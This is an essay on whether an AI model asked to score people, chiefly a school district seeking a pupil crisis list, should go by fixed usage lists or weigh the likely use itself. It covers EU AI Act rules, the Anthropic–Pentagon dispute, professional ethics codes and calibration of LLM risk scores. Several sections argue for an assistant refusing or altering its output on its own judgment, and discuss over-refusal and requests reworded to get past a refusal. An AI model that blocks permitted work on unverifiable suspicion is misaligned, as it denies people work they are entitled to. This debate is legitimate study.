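The EU's ban on social scoring binds companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them, in the public and private sectors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Somebody must supply or use an AI system. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must lead to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, is disproportionate to the behaviour, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

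A number, ranking or label can count as a score. The ban can apply even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a significant enough part in it. It can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from social media activity. Ordinary credit scoring and fraud detection remain legal if they use relevant data for a defined purpose and comply with other laws.

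So the most famous ban on scoring depends on how people use the score. The same score may be legal in one office and illegal in another, and the guidelines call for judging case by case whether the contexts are related and the treatment is proportionate. This was hard to avoid, because a ban on all scoring would also cover exams and loan decisions. But an assistant therefore can't apply this item on the list just by reading the request.

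The Act also prohibits using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may not, for example, use it to flag a man as a likely burglar because of his age, district and temperament. *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* applies this rule to OpenAI's customers. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity, such as a suspect's fingerprints on the window of a burgled house.

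A second list, one tier below the bans, covers high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. These uses include selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, admitting and assessing students, and several kinds of police work. A system in these areas can be exempt from the high-risk label if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

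Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Since a provider could otherwise protect itself by specifying only innocent uses, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they manage risks. This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A company that sells a tool for assigning pupils to courses should probably foresee that a head teacher will use the results to decide whom to exclude.

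Because a general assistant has no single purpose, the Act can shift a provider's duties to the party that chose the use. If a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats the deployer as its provider. An employer that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants could take on the duties of a company that builds hiring software, including technical documentation and an assessment that the system complies. Few small employers could carry out those duties, however, and many won't know they have them. It's also less clear whether a manager who pastes in forty applications one afternoon has changed the assistant's intended purpose.

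The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing them since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action over social scoring when it published its analysis. Under the Act as passed in 2024, duties on the listed high-risk uses were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

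### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A developer's list is useful only if the developer still enforces it when a powerful customer objects. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this in 2026.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described a September 2025 Semafor report that Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and immigration authorities. One official objected that the policy made a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies work.

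Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

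The government's argument starts from accountability. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. DW reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also denied Anthropic's fear of mass surveillance of Americans, saying that the military had no interest in it and that it was illegal.

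If that is right, the military would lose nothing by accepting the clause. But an exception for mass surveillance only matters where the surveillance is lawful, or where the two sides disagree about whether it is, and "any lawful use" would let the government decide those cases. Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values, and that the technology can't handle some uses reliably. It also said it had never tried to limit uses ad hoc. It later said its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

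That is an argument for a fixed list, because a customer can read two exceptions in a contract before signing and plan around them, but it can't plan around a model that might object during a mission. The department wasn't reassured. It pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails, and to an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

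The courts have split over the designation, which the department made under two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck it down under one of them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

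On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. It held that the law required no bad motive, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted subversion and deceit, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the company's replacement would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reports.

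Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still going in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

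If the ruling stands, a developer that wants to sell to the American military will find it risky to keep any prohibition the military dislikes. That weakens developers' lists where the deployer has the most power to coerce. It's also a reason to put such limits in law, because a defence secretary can't remove a law by threatening a supplier, although a legislature may not pass one.

### The school district's file

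None of these lists has an entry for a school that wants to know which pupils are likely to be in crisis, so the district would have to work out which entries come closest.

OpenAI's ban on classifying people by their social behaviour or inferring sensitive attributes seems to prohibit the crisis list altogether, because the district's file includes disciplinary records and a pupil's mental health is a highly sensitive attribute. This would rule out the counsellor's offer as well as the police visit. But OpenAI also allows schools to infer pupils' emotions when necessary for medical or safety reasons, which suggests that it didn't mean to forbid this kind of work. A cautious district would give up a possibly useful programme that a less cautious one would run.

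Anthropic's education entry covers admissions, important exams, misconduct and suspensions, but not crisis flags. Its medical entry includes assessing a mental health condition. If the flag counts as such an assessment, a qualified person must review it and the district must tell the pupil that AI was involved. If the flag is internal analysis that helps a counsellor decide whom to talk to, neither duty applies. In law enforcement, Claude may not suggest decisions to investigate or detain people. That rule would probably cover a list made to help police take pupils for compulsory psychiatric examination, but it less clearly covers a welfare visit, where the police suspect nobody of a crime.

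Google requires human supervision for automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas. Its examples of these areas include healthcare and social welfare but not education. The district could also say that its staff make all the decisions.

A European district would have to consider the social scoring ban. A year of attendance and disciplinary records looks like social behaviour over a period of time, so whether the ban applied would depend on how pupils were treated as a result. It's hard to call an optional conversation with a counsellor unfavourable. Sending police to a child's home at night, partly because of visits to the school nurse, might well be disproportionate and unrelated to the reason the school kept those records. The high-risk list doesn't clearly cover this use, since its education entries concern admission, assessment, the level of education a pupil can get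 and cheating in tests. A crisis list might come under the entry on public services if the school used it to ration counselling.

The lists work well when the request reveals the use. If the district writes that it wants names of people for the police to detain, Anthropic's rule gives a clear answer, and every district that writes the same thing should get the same answer. If the district doesn't mention the use, somebody has to decide which entry applies. Letting the district decide comes close to leaving the use to the deployer. If the assistant asks, or infers the answer from the prompt, it is weighing the likely use after all.

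Legislators or developers could reduce the problem by adding an entry to the list of prohibited uses. It might bar schools from passing AI-generated risk lists to the police unless a staff member has separate evidence that a particular child is in immediate danger. Districts could read the rule in advance, parents could enforce it if the law gave them a right to, and an assistant could state it whenever it produced such a list. But only someone who had already seen what happens when schools send these lists to the police could write the rule, and it would not cover the next use that nobody has thought to prohibit.

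## The case for an assistant that weighs the likely use itself

On the third view, the assistant should think about who sends requests like the district's, what they are likely to do with the list, and what would then happen to the pupils. The answers should affect how it helps, and occasionally whether it helps. The assistant can still obey a few absolute prohibitions in extreme cases and use judgement for everything else. In those other cases it rarely has to refuse, because it can also ask a question or change what it hands over.

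### Uses that nobody has listed

Developers often revise their lists after they see misuse. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises its policy every year, and the latest version draws on new patterns of misuse from the past year, including surveillance. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, so the old wording probably covered much of this misuse. Even so, a deployer who invented a harmful use in December 2025 could have had eleven months before a rule mentioned it, whereas an assistant with some judgement can react to the first request.

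Suppose a landlord asks which applicants are most likely to complain to the housing authority. A developer's list of prohibited uses is unlikely to name this one, although a lawyer might stretch a broad rule on social scoring to cover it. An assistant that considers why a landlord would want to know can see that the landlord will probably turn away tenants who insist on repairs. But a tenants' charity might want almost the same ranking to help the people least likely to complain, who may be afraid to. A rule against predicting complaints would block both requests, and an assistant that scores as asked would fulfil both.

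### The scored person's absence

Someone who asks an assistant for a business plan is usually the one harmed if the plan is bad, and can argue with it or throw it away. But when a district asks for a crisis list, much of the harm from a bad list falls on the pupils, who can't correct the file or object to the question.

The usual pressures on an assistant don't protect the pupil either. She isn't a customer, so competition for customers doesn't help her. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, but she never rates one. An assistant that attends only to the person typing will therefore neglect her interests unless the district cares about them or the law requires the district to protect them. Supporters of judgement conclude that the assistant should give her interests some weight of its own accord, since nobody else in the conversation is sure to.

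This doesn't make the assistant her representative, since it has never spoken to her and may misjudge what she wants. A pupil who is thinking about suicide might be glad that a counsellor found her, so a refusal can also harm her. Her absence is a reason to consider how each possible answer would affect her, and in many cases this will favour producing the list.

### One model in place of many people

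The worry that one company's refusal binds every district applies to compliance as well. Human analysts asked for a police list would respond differently from one another, and some would ask awkward questions, whereas copies of one model will mostly respond alike. If the model is wrong to refuse or wrong to comply, the same mistake will be repeated in nearly every district that makes the request.

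Models also replace people who could have objected. To compile the district's list by hand, staff would have to read 10,000 files. At ten minutes a file, that would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Several people would probably share the job, and some of them would know the pupils. One might ask what the list was for, or tell a union or a local reporter about it. An assistant can do the work in an afternoon without any of them hearing about it.

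These people gave only limited protection. Clerks have compiled plenty of terrible lists without complaint, and the school counsellor who called the police to a girl's home felt she had no choice. But large coercive projects used to need the cooperation of many people, and a few of them sometimes refused. If a model that never objects does the work instead, that check disappears without anyone having decided to remove it.

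### What psychologists must ask

Courts, employers and schools have long paid psychologists to assess people who didn't ask to be assessed, so the profession's rules are a useful comparison. The main American rules are in the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). A task force is revising them, and the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, lists a session on the current draft.

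Under the code, a psychologist who accepts a request from a third party must try to clarify at the outset who the client is and how the results will probably be used. Psychologists who work through an organisation also explain beforehand to clients, and "when appropriate" to the people directly affected, the probable uses of the information and who will have access to it. They normally need informed consent for an assessment, but not for testing that the law requires or for routine testing in schools and workplaces, so the person assessed doesn't always have a veto.

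Psychologists may give an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. If they can't examine the person, they must record their efforts to do so, explain how the lack of an examination affects the reliability of their opinion, and limit their conclusions. They may work from records alone when an examination isn't warranted, but they have to explain this and name their sources.

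Psychologists' duties continue after the assessment. If they learn that someone is misusing their work, they must take reasonable steps to correct or minimise the misuse. They may withhold test data to protect people from substantial harm. They also remain responsible for how they apply and interpret a test when an automated service scores it.

A psychologist who received the district's 10,000 files would therefore ask who would see the list, and would point out that nobody had examined the pupils. The psychologist wouldn't necessarily refuse. Under these rules, asking about the purpose is a normal part of a proper assessment, and is no more an accusation than a pharmacist's question about other medicines. An assistant that scores as asked might ask the same question to make its scores accurate, but a psychologist can also use the answer to decide what to release.

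The code relies on judgement throughout. It uses words such as "reasonably" and "appropriate" partly to avoid rigid rules that would soon be out of date. It also states that conduct it doesn't mention may be ethical or unethical, which is close to the argument against relying on lists.

### Psychologists and interrogations

The profession has also had to decide what its members may do when a government wants help with coercion. In 2005, after reports that psychologists had taken part in interrogations at Guantánamo Bay, a task force of the association concluded that psychologists could ethically consult on national security interrogations, according to *Psychologists Outline Interrogation Ethics*. They were to keep in mind their obligations to people other than their clients, including the detainees, which in practice left much to each psychologist's judgment.

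An independent investigation later documented that leaders of the American Psychological Association had colluded with the Pentagon and with the CIA's torture programmes, according to Democracy Now!'s *We Won't Torture Anymore* (2015). In August 2015 the association's council voted 156 to 1, with seven abstentions and one recusal, to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations (American Psychological Association, *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations*, 2015).

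The American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015) says psychologists may not conduct, supervise, attend "or otherwise assist" any national security interrogation for military or intelligence bodies or their contractors, or advise on conditions of confinement insofar as the advice might facilitate such an interrogation. They may still advise on general policy for humane methods of gathering information if the advice is unrelated to a specific interrogation. The ban does not cover domestic police interrogations in which detainees have all the protections of the US Constitution. A psychologist could therefore give the same advice in both kinds of interrogation and break the rule only in the national security one.

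The association also explained in its resolution why it didn't simply defer to the law. The Bush administration had used its own interpretation of the treaty against torture to justify its interrogation methods, so the association said that professional policy should not depend on a statute or executive order that a later Congress or president could rescind. A developer could give much the same reason for refusing a contract that allows "any lawful use".

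This history supports the idea that experts should care about how clients use their work, but it is awkward for the idea that they should decide case by case. The profession tried discretion under pressure from a powerful client, then replaced it with a fixed prohibition. Supporters of judgement can answer that the prohibition came ten years after the permissive report, and that until then detainees had only the judgement of individual psychologists to protect them. The two approaches may therefore work best in sequence, with experts relying on judgement until a rule is written.

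### Physicians and executions

The American Medical Association has barred physicians, including those who support the death penalty, from taking part in executions since 1980. It has no position on capital punishment itself, according to American Medical News (2004).

The rule covers much more than giving the injection. *Capital punishment*, an opinion in the American Medical Association's ethics code, defines participation to include monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, giving technical advice about an execution, and determining whether a prisoner is mentally competent to be executed. A physician may still testify about a prisoner's diagnosis as it relates to competence, because a judge or hearing officer weighs that testimony with the other evidence and makes the decision.

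The rule on tranquillisers is particularly relevant to scoring. A physician may not prescribe them as part of the execution procedure, but may give them to a condemned prisoner who voluntarily asks for relief from anxiety while awaiting execution. The same drug can therefore be forbidden or allowed for the same patient, depending on its purpose and whether the patient asked for relief.

An assessment alone can raise the same problem. Sutton (2024), in *Bucklew v. Precythe*, describes a physician who had examined a prisoner on death row and was then asked for a medical opinion comparing methods of execution. Nobody wanted the physician to give the injection, but such an opinion could well count as technical advice about an execution. The American Medical Association's *AMA to Supreme Court* describes the association's brief, which cites the Hippocratic Oath's promise not to give a lethal drug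 or "advise such a plan."

Some physicians who have taken part in executions reject the rule, and believe they were doing a doctor's job by preventing needless pain. *Lethal Injection and Physicians* replies that an execution harms the prisoner with no offsetting benefit, so participation is unethical even if the doctor isn't practising medicine at the time. The dissenters' argument is stronger for scores, and an assistant that refuses has to take it seriously. If the district is going to send police to somebody's home whatever the assistant does, a careful assistant might produce a list with far fewer false flags than the district's own formula, sparing hundreds of children a visit.

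The physicians' rule also did not stop executions. American Medical News counted 191 executions in the United States from 2001 to October 2004, and 189 of them were by lethal injection, the method that looks most like a medical procedure.

### Where the comparison fails

The comparison holds in several respects. In each case, a skilled person works for one party and affects another who may have had no choice. Both professions have also decided that a client's legal authority doesn't settle what their members may do.

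But a psychologist can lose their licence. The association can expel members who break its code and notify other bodies, including licensing boards. An assistant faces no comparable penalty. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that describes the values and conduct it wants from the model, but Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that in practice this is a tool for training the model and not a source of legal liability. A pupil harmed by a psychologist's bad judgement can complain to a board, but if an assistant misjudges her case, she would have to write to a company that doesn't know her.

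A professional also usually knows more about the case. A school psychologist can interview the pupil, call her teacher and find out what happened to the last list. The assistant may have only a prompt and a file, so its suspicions about the district are less reliable. But its scores are less reliable for the same reason, and a psychologist who knew so little would have to say so and limit the conclusions.

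A model's refusal is also weaker evidence than a person's that something is wrong. A model loses nothing by refusing, whereas a psychologist who refuses an employer may lose a job and is unlikely to do it on a whim. Both associations try to reduce the risk to members who refuse. The physicians' rule lets a doctor who objects to assessing competence transfer the prisoner to a colleague, and the psychologists asked the government to offer members at prohibited sites a posting elsewhere. With a model, the district can also start a new conversation and reword the request until it complies, which it could hardly do with an employee who remembers the first attempt.

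These differences are good reasons to give an assistant less discretion than a psychologist, but they matter more for some kinds of discretion than others. An assistant needs no licence to ask who will receive a list, and an unnecessary question does little harm. A flat refusal is harder to justify, because it depends on facts the assistant can't check and because nobody can appeal against it.

### A break-even calculation

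Because a model gives similar answers to similar requests, its reply works as a policy for everyone who sends that request. The assistant can therefore choose the reply that would do the most good across all the districts that might have sent the same words, without having to decide whether this district is lying.

Let q be the share of senders who would use the result coercively. Each legitimate use is worth B, and each coercive use does harm H. The assistant's help accounts for only a fraction u of that harm, because some of it would have happened anyway. On average, helping a sender gains (1 − q) × B and loses q × H × u. Helping is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger, which means as long as

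q < B / (B + Hu)

If B is 1, H is 50 and u is 0.5, the limit is 1/26, or about 3.8%. If more than one sender in 26 would use the list coercively, the assistant does more harm than good by giving it to all of them. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for school districts.

The result depends heavily on u. If the deployer could easily get the score another way, the assistant's help makes little difference to the harm, and the limit rises.

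| Fraction of the harm due to the assistant (u) | Highest share of coercive users at which helping is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 16.7% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

An official who gets a refusal from one company can often go to another, or hire a statistician. When Hall tested five models in March 2026, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request to help with authoritarian projects, but Grok complied with half of them and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. DeepSeek produced a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

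Developers should still be careful with this excuse, because each of them can truthfully say that a competitor would have helped, and if they all act on it, every request succeeds. Alternatives also make the assistant's help less valuable to legitimate users, who can go elsewhere too. If the assistant accounts for the same fraction of the benefit as of the harm, u cancels out and the limit falls back to 1/51, or 2.0%. So alternatives strengthen the case for helping only when coercive users can reach them more easily than legitimate users can. That may be true of a police force with its own analysts, but is probably less true of a school with its own police officer.

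The calculation also changes how bad an assistant's mistaken suspicions look. In the earlier example of 1,000 districts, the assistant rightly suspected 30 of the 50 that would pass the names to the police and wrongly suspected 95 others, so most of its refusals were mistakes. With the same illustrative values, each coercive use it assists counts as a loss of 25, and the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Legitimate districts helped | Coercive districts helped | Net value |
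|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 950 | 50 | 950 − 1,250 = −300 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the districts it suspects | 855 | 20 | 855 − 500 = 355 |

Even this poor judge does better than either blanket policy. But if u is 0.02, helping everyone is worth 900 and judging only 835. Judging is therefore most valuable when the harm is serious and the assistant's help is hard to replace. It stops working if coercive districts learn what to leave out of their prompts.

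In practice, nobody knows q. A developer with access to millions of requests can estimate it better than a model responding to one, but even the developer rarely learns how a list was used. Adding up benefits and harms also allows small gains for many pupils to outweigh a frightening night for one, which some people will reject whatever the totals. The calculation also includes only helping and refusing, but asking who will receive the list might keep most of the benefit and prevent some of the harm.

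### Paternalism and private discretion

When a district wants to send police to pupils' homes, an assistant that hesitates to help is protecting the pupils. Critics call this paternalistic, but paternalism normally means overriding people's choices for their own good, as when an assistant won't tell an adult how to train for a dangerous climb. The hesitation may be mistaken or annoying, but people's right to run their own lives is no argument against it, because the district is making a choice about other people.

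The charge is stronger when applied to the pupils. An assistant that refuses to score them has decided on their behalf that they are better off unscored, and some of them would disagree. The best answer is for the assistant to favour results that leave pupils a choice, such as a list for a counsellor whose offer of help they can decline. Tone also matters, because a district with a good wellbeing team will resent a lecture on surveillance but probably won't mind a brief question that the assistant asks every district.

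Supporters of this position have to concede that it gives moral discretion to a private company's product. Somebody has to decide how bad a police visit is compared with a missed offer of counselling, and here the company's staff decide, at least roughly, when they train the model. Hall notes that a lab leader who could alter a model at will might gain tremendous power, and that tests of the public version wouldn't reveal the change.

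Publicly agreed standards could limit that discretion. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) found that Claude's constitution doesn't clearly integrate some human rights. It called this regrettable because AI systems like Claude have global reach and many states have little capacity or interest in regulating them. The Integrity Institute likewise thinks such documents should address human rights principles more explicitly. A developer that tied its model's judgement to those principles would be applying a standard it hadn't invented, although it would still interpret that standard itself.

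Supporters can correctly reply that a policy of compliance is also the developer's choice, and that it favors whoever already has power over the people on the list. But this doesn't give the developer a mandate or show that it should use its discretion everywhere. The developer has little reason to interfere when a landlord ranks forty applicants by income, because the likely harm is modest and a spreadsheet would do the same job. It has much more reason when a single request could send police to a thousand homes and no one else is likely to ask what the list is for.

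## Whether a score can be separated from its use

The case for letting the district decide how to use a list assumes that scoring pupils is separate from deciding what to do about them. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated a similar assumption, that scientists can report what the evidence shows without judging how much it would matter if they were wrong.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

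Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep values out of their reasoning. Many philosophers at the time accepted that values affect which problems scientists study, but thought they had no place in the reasoning itself. Rudner pointed out that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, though evidence never proves one completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that it is probable enough, and that threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

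In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child with it, and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits them both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for those whose decisions are less risky. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide. To make a separate judgement for each instead, the scientist would have to know what the vaccine is for.

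Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 14% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 14%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

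### Flags

If the district asks for flags, Rudner's argument applies almost unchanged, because someone has to decide how much risk warrants a flag. The right threshold follows from choosing the action with the best expected result, a rule Jeffrey also used.

Let p be the probability that a pupil will be in crisis. Let F be the cost of a false flag and M the cost of a miss, meaning a pupil in crisis who gets no flag. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the pupil then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging her has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is better when

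(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of F to M matters, so nobody has to put a price in dollars on a frightened child.

Suppose a flag leads to an offer of counselling. An unnecessary offer wastes a little staff time, but a pupil the school misses may get no help. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold for flagging is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose a flag sends the police to the pupil's home. A visit to a child who was fine can do real harm, and a pupil the police don't visit may still get help from someone else. If a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%.

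About 14% of the 1,140 pupils on the district's list will be in crisis, which is well above one threshold and far below the other. The table shows what happens if the district acts on the whole list or ignores it. Each column uses a different unit, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| | Offer of counselling | Police visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false flag | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of a miss | 19 | 1 |
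| Threshold | 5% | 90% |
| Cost of acting on all 1,140 flags | 980 | 8,820 |
| Cost of acting on none of them | 3,040 | 160 |

One list can't serve both counsellors and police. Offering counselling to everyone on the list costs about a third as much as offering it to nobody, while sending the police to everyone on it costs 55 times as much as sending them to nobody. A list that suited the police would be just as useless to the counsellors, since it would leave out every pupil with a risk between 5% and 90%, which might be all of them.

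These harm values are invented, and a district could reasonably choose others. But police visits to everyone on this list would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than six times as bad as a false flag. The formula also favors police visits, because it assumes that a visit does no harm to a pupil who is in crisis. If a visit would hurt her as much as being missed, it isn't justified however likely she is to be in crisis.

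When nobody supplies a threshold, 50% is a common default. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) note in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that this cutoff minimises the number of mistakes if the probabilities are right. It therefore treats a false flag and a miss as equally bad, which would be wrong for both of the district's possible uses.

Some requests leave the threshold for a "yes" unclear. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, researchers gave GPT-4o a clinical note from a patient's first day in hospital and asked for a "Yes" or "No" answer. They told the model to predict whether the patient was at "high risk" of dying in hospital, but in the same prompt told it to answer yes if the note suggested that the patient was "at risk". The second wording could mean a much lower threshold, and the prompt gave no number for either.

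A label such as "low risk" also depends on a threshold. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists, using the records of 216 patients with bleeding from a burst artery near the brain. Some of these patients later lost blood flow to part of the brain. The model separated the patients who had this complication from the others about as well as the specialists did, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 against their 0.71 to 0.76. But it called the risk low in only 21.8% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists. It wrongly called fewer of the patients who went on to have the complication low risk, but raised more false alarms about the rest.

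### Judgements inside a score

Jeffrey's reply works much better for scores. If the assistant gives a pupil 14%, a counsellor and a police officer can each apply their own threshold, such as 5% for the counsellor and 90% for the officer. Douglas objects in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make value judgements before they report a result, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret findings.

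The main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and mounted slices of the rats' livers on slides. Three sets of pathologists later examined the same slides and reported different numbers of tumours. The last group, seven experts using new standards, still disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which saves industry money and may endanger the public, while one who treats them all as cancer does the reverse. A regulator who sees only the final cancer rate can't correct for either choice.

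The district's file also has borderline cases. Suppose the nurse wrote that a girl felt sick before a maths test and asked to go home. Her sickness could be a stomach bug, ordinary nerves or a sign of something serious, and an assistant that always assumes the worst will produce higher scores. Somebody also had to decide who counted as "in crisis" last year. A school that counts only hospital admissions will have a lower base rate than one that counts every referral to a psychiatrist.

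Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that estimating the uncertainty in each of these judgements and carrying it through to the final score doesn't fully solve the problem. Often nobody knows the error rate, as with death certificates that record a rare cancer. Somebody also still has to decide whether the estimate of uncertainty is good enough, which was Rudner's point. Douglas writes that, as far as she knows, Rudner's critics never addressed this point. Jeffrey did address it in his conclusion, although he hardly refuted it.

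*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) goes further and argues that people construct probabilities through their modelling choices rather than discover them. The same girl might have a 2% risk when grouped with all pupils in the district and a 14% risk when grouped with pupils who share her attendance record. Each figure can be correct for its group, but neither is the single true probability that she will be in crisis.

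An assistant also has to choose how to present a score. It could truthfully tell the district that a flagged pupil is seven times as likely as average to be in crisis, or that six flags in seven are false. The first makes the list sound more useful. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, which is a version of Rudner's conclusion.

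These arguments show that a score is never entirely neutral, but they don't make it equivalent to a flag. Reading a nurse's note differently might move a pupil from 10% to 14%, whereas changing the use moves the threshold from 5% to 90%. It may also help if the assistant doesn't know the use while it reads the file. Douglas thinks it helps if pathologists don't know which rats received dioxin, because people tend to see what they want to see. An assistant that reads every ambiguous note as innocent because it dislikes the police would no longer be giving its honest estimate.

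### How well calibrated the scores are

Comparing a score with a threshold only makes sense if the score is roughly right. Scores are calibrated for a population if 14% of the people who receive a score of 14% go on to have the outcome, and so on for every other score. Calibration alone is not enough. If 2% of 10,000 pupils go on to have the outcome, an assistant that gave every pupil a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish between pupils.

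Cruz and colleagues point out that calibration also depends on the population, and that one set of scores generally can't be calibrated for several populations at once. An assistant that isn't told where a file came from may not know whether crises are common or rare in the population it covers.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models, all now old, on five tasks built from US Census data, such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Models trained to follow instructions were overconfident when the researchers took the probabilities from their multiple-choice answers. When the researchers asked the same models to state the probability as a number, the models were much better calibrated but ranked people slightly less well. So a person's score depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

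A model can often rank people well even when the probabilities it gives are badly wrong. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, adapted a small open model to medical records and had it estimate, 24 hours after patients arrived in hospital, how likely they were to die there. It ranked the patients very well, with an AUC of 0.926, but its average prediction was 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. A hospital that used these predictions to flag everyone with a risk above 5% would probably flag a great many people who were in little danger.

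Lee and colleagues corrected this fairly easily. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.286, where 0 is perfect. They rescaled the predictions using only 50 local cases with known outcomes, which cut the gap to about 0.03 without changing the order of the patients. A district could try the same with last year's pupils, but it would first need reliable records of who had been in crisis, and a random sample of 50 pupils would include only about one who had been.

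The best way to correct a score can also depend on the decision it will inform. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* reports that raw probabilities for three medical conditions bunched near 0 and 1, and that recalibration made them much more accurate. But for two of the conditions, Platt scaling, the recalibration method Lee and colleagues used, left the predictions less useful for decisions than the raw ones because it squeezed them into a narrow range. When almost everyone's score falls on the same side of a threshold, the scores can't help anyone decide whom to treat.

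GPT-5.5 Thinking did better without any repair. In the study by Ay and colleagues, its probabilities were close to the observed rates on day one and only modestly too high by day five. The study covered a single hospital where the complication was common, affecting about 30% of the patients in the main analysis. The model was much worse at judging its own reliability. Its average confidence was about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were mistaken. Ren and colleagues likewise found that older models' predictions of how well they would do on a task were a comparatively poor guide to how well they did. An assistant may therefore give the district a decent probability but be unable to say how much to trust it, which is a practical example of Rudner's objection.

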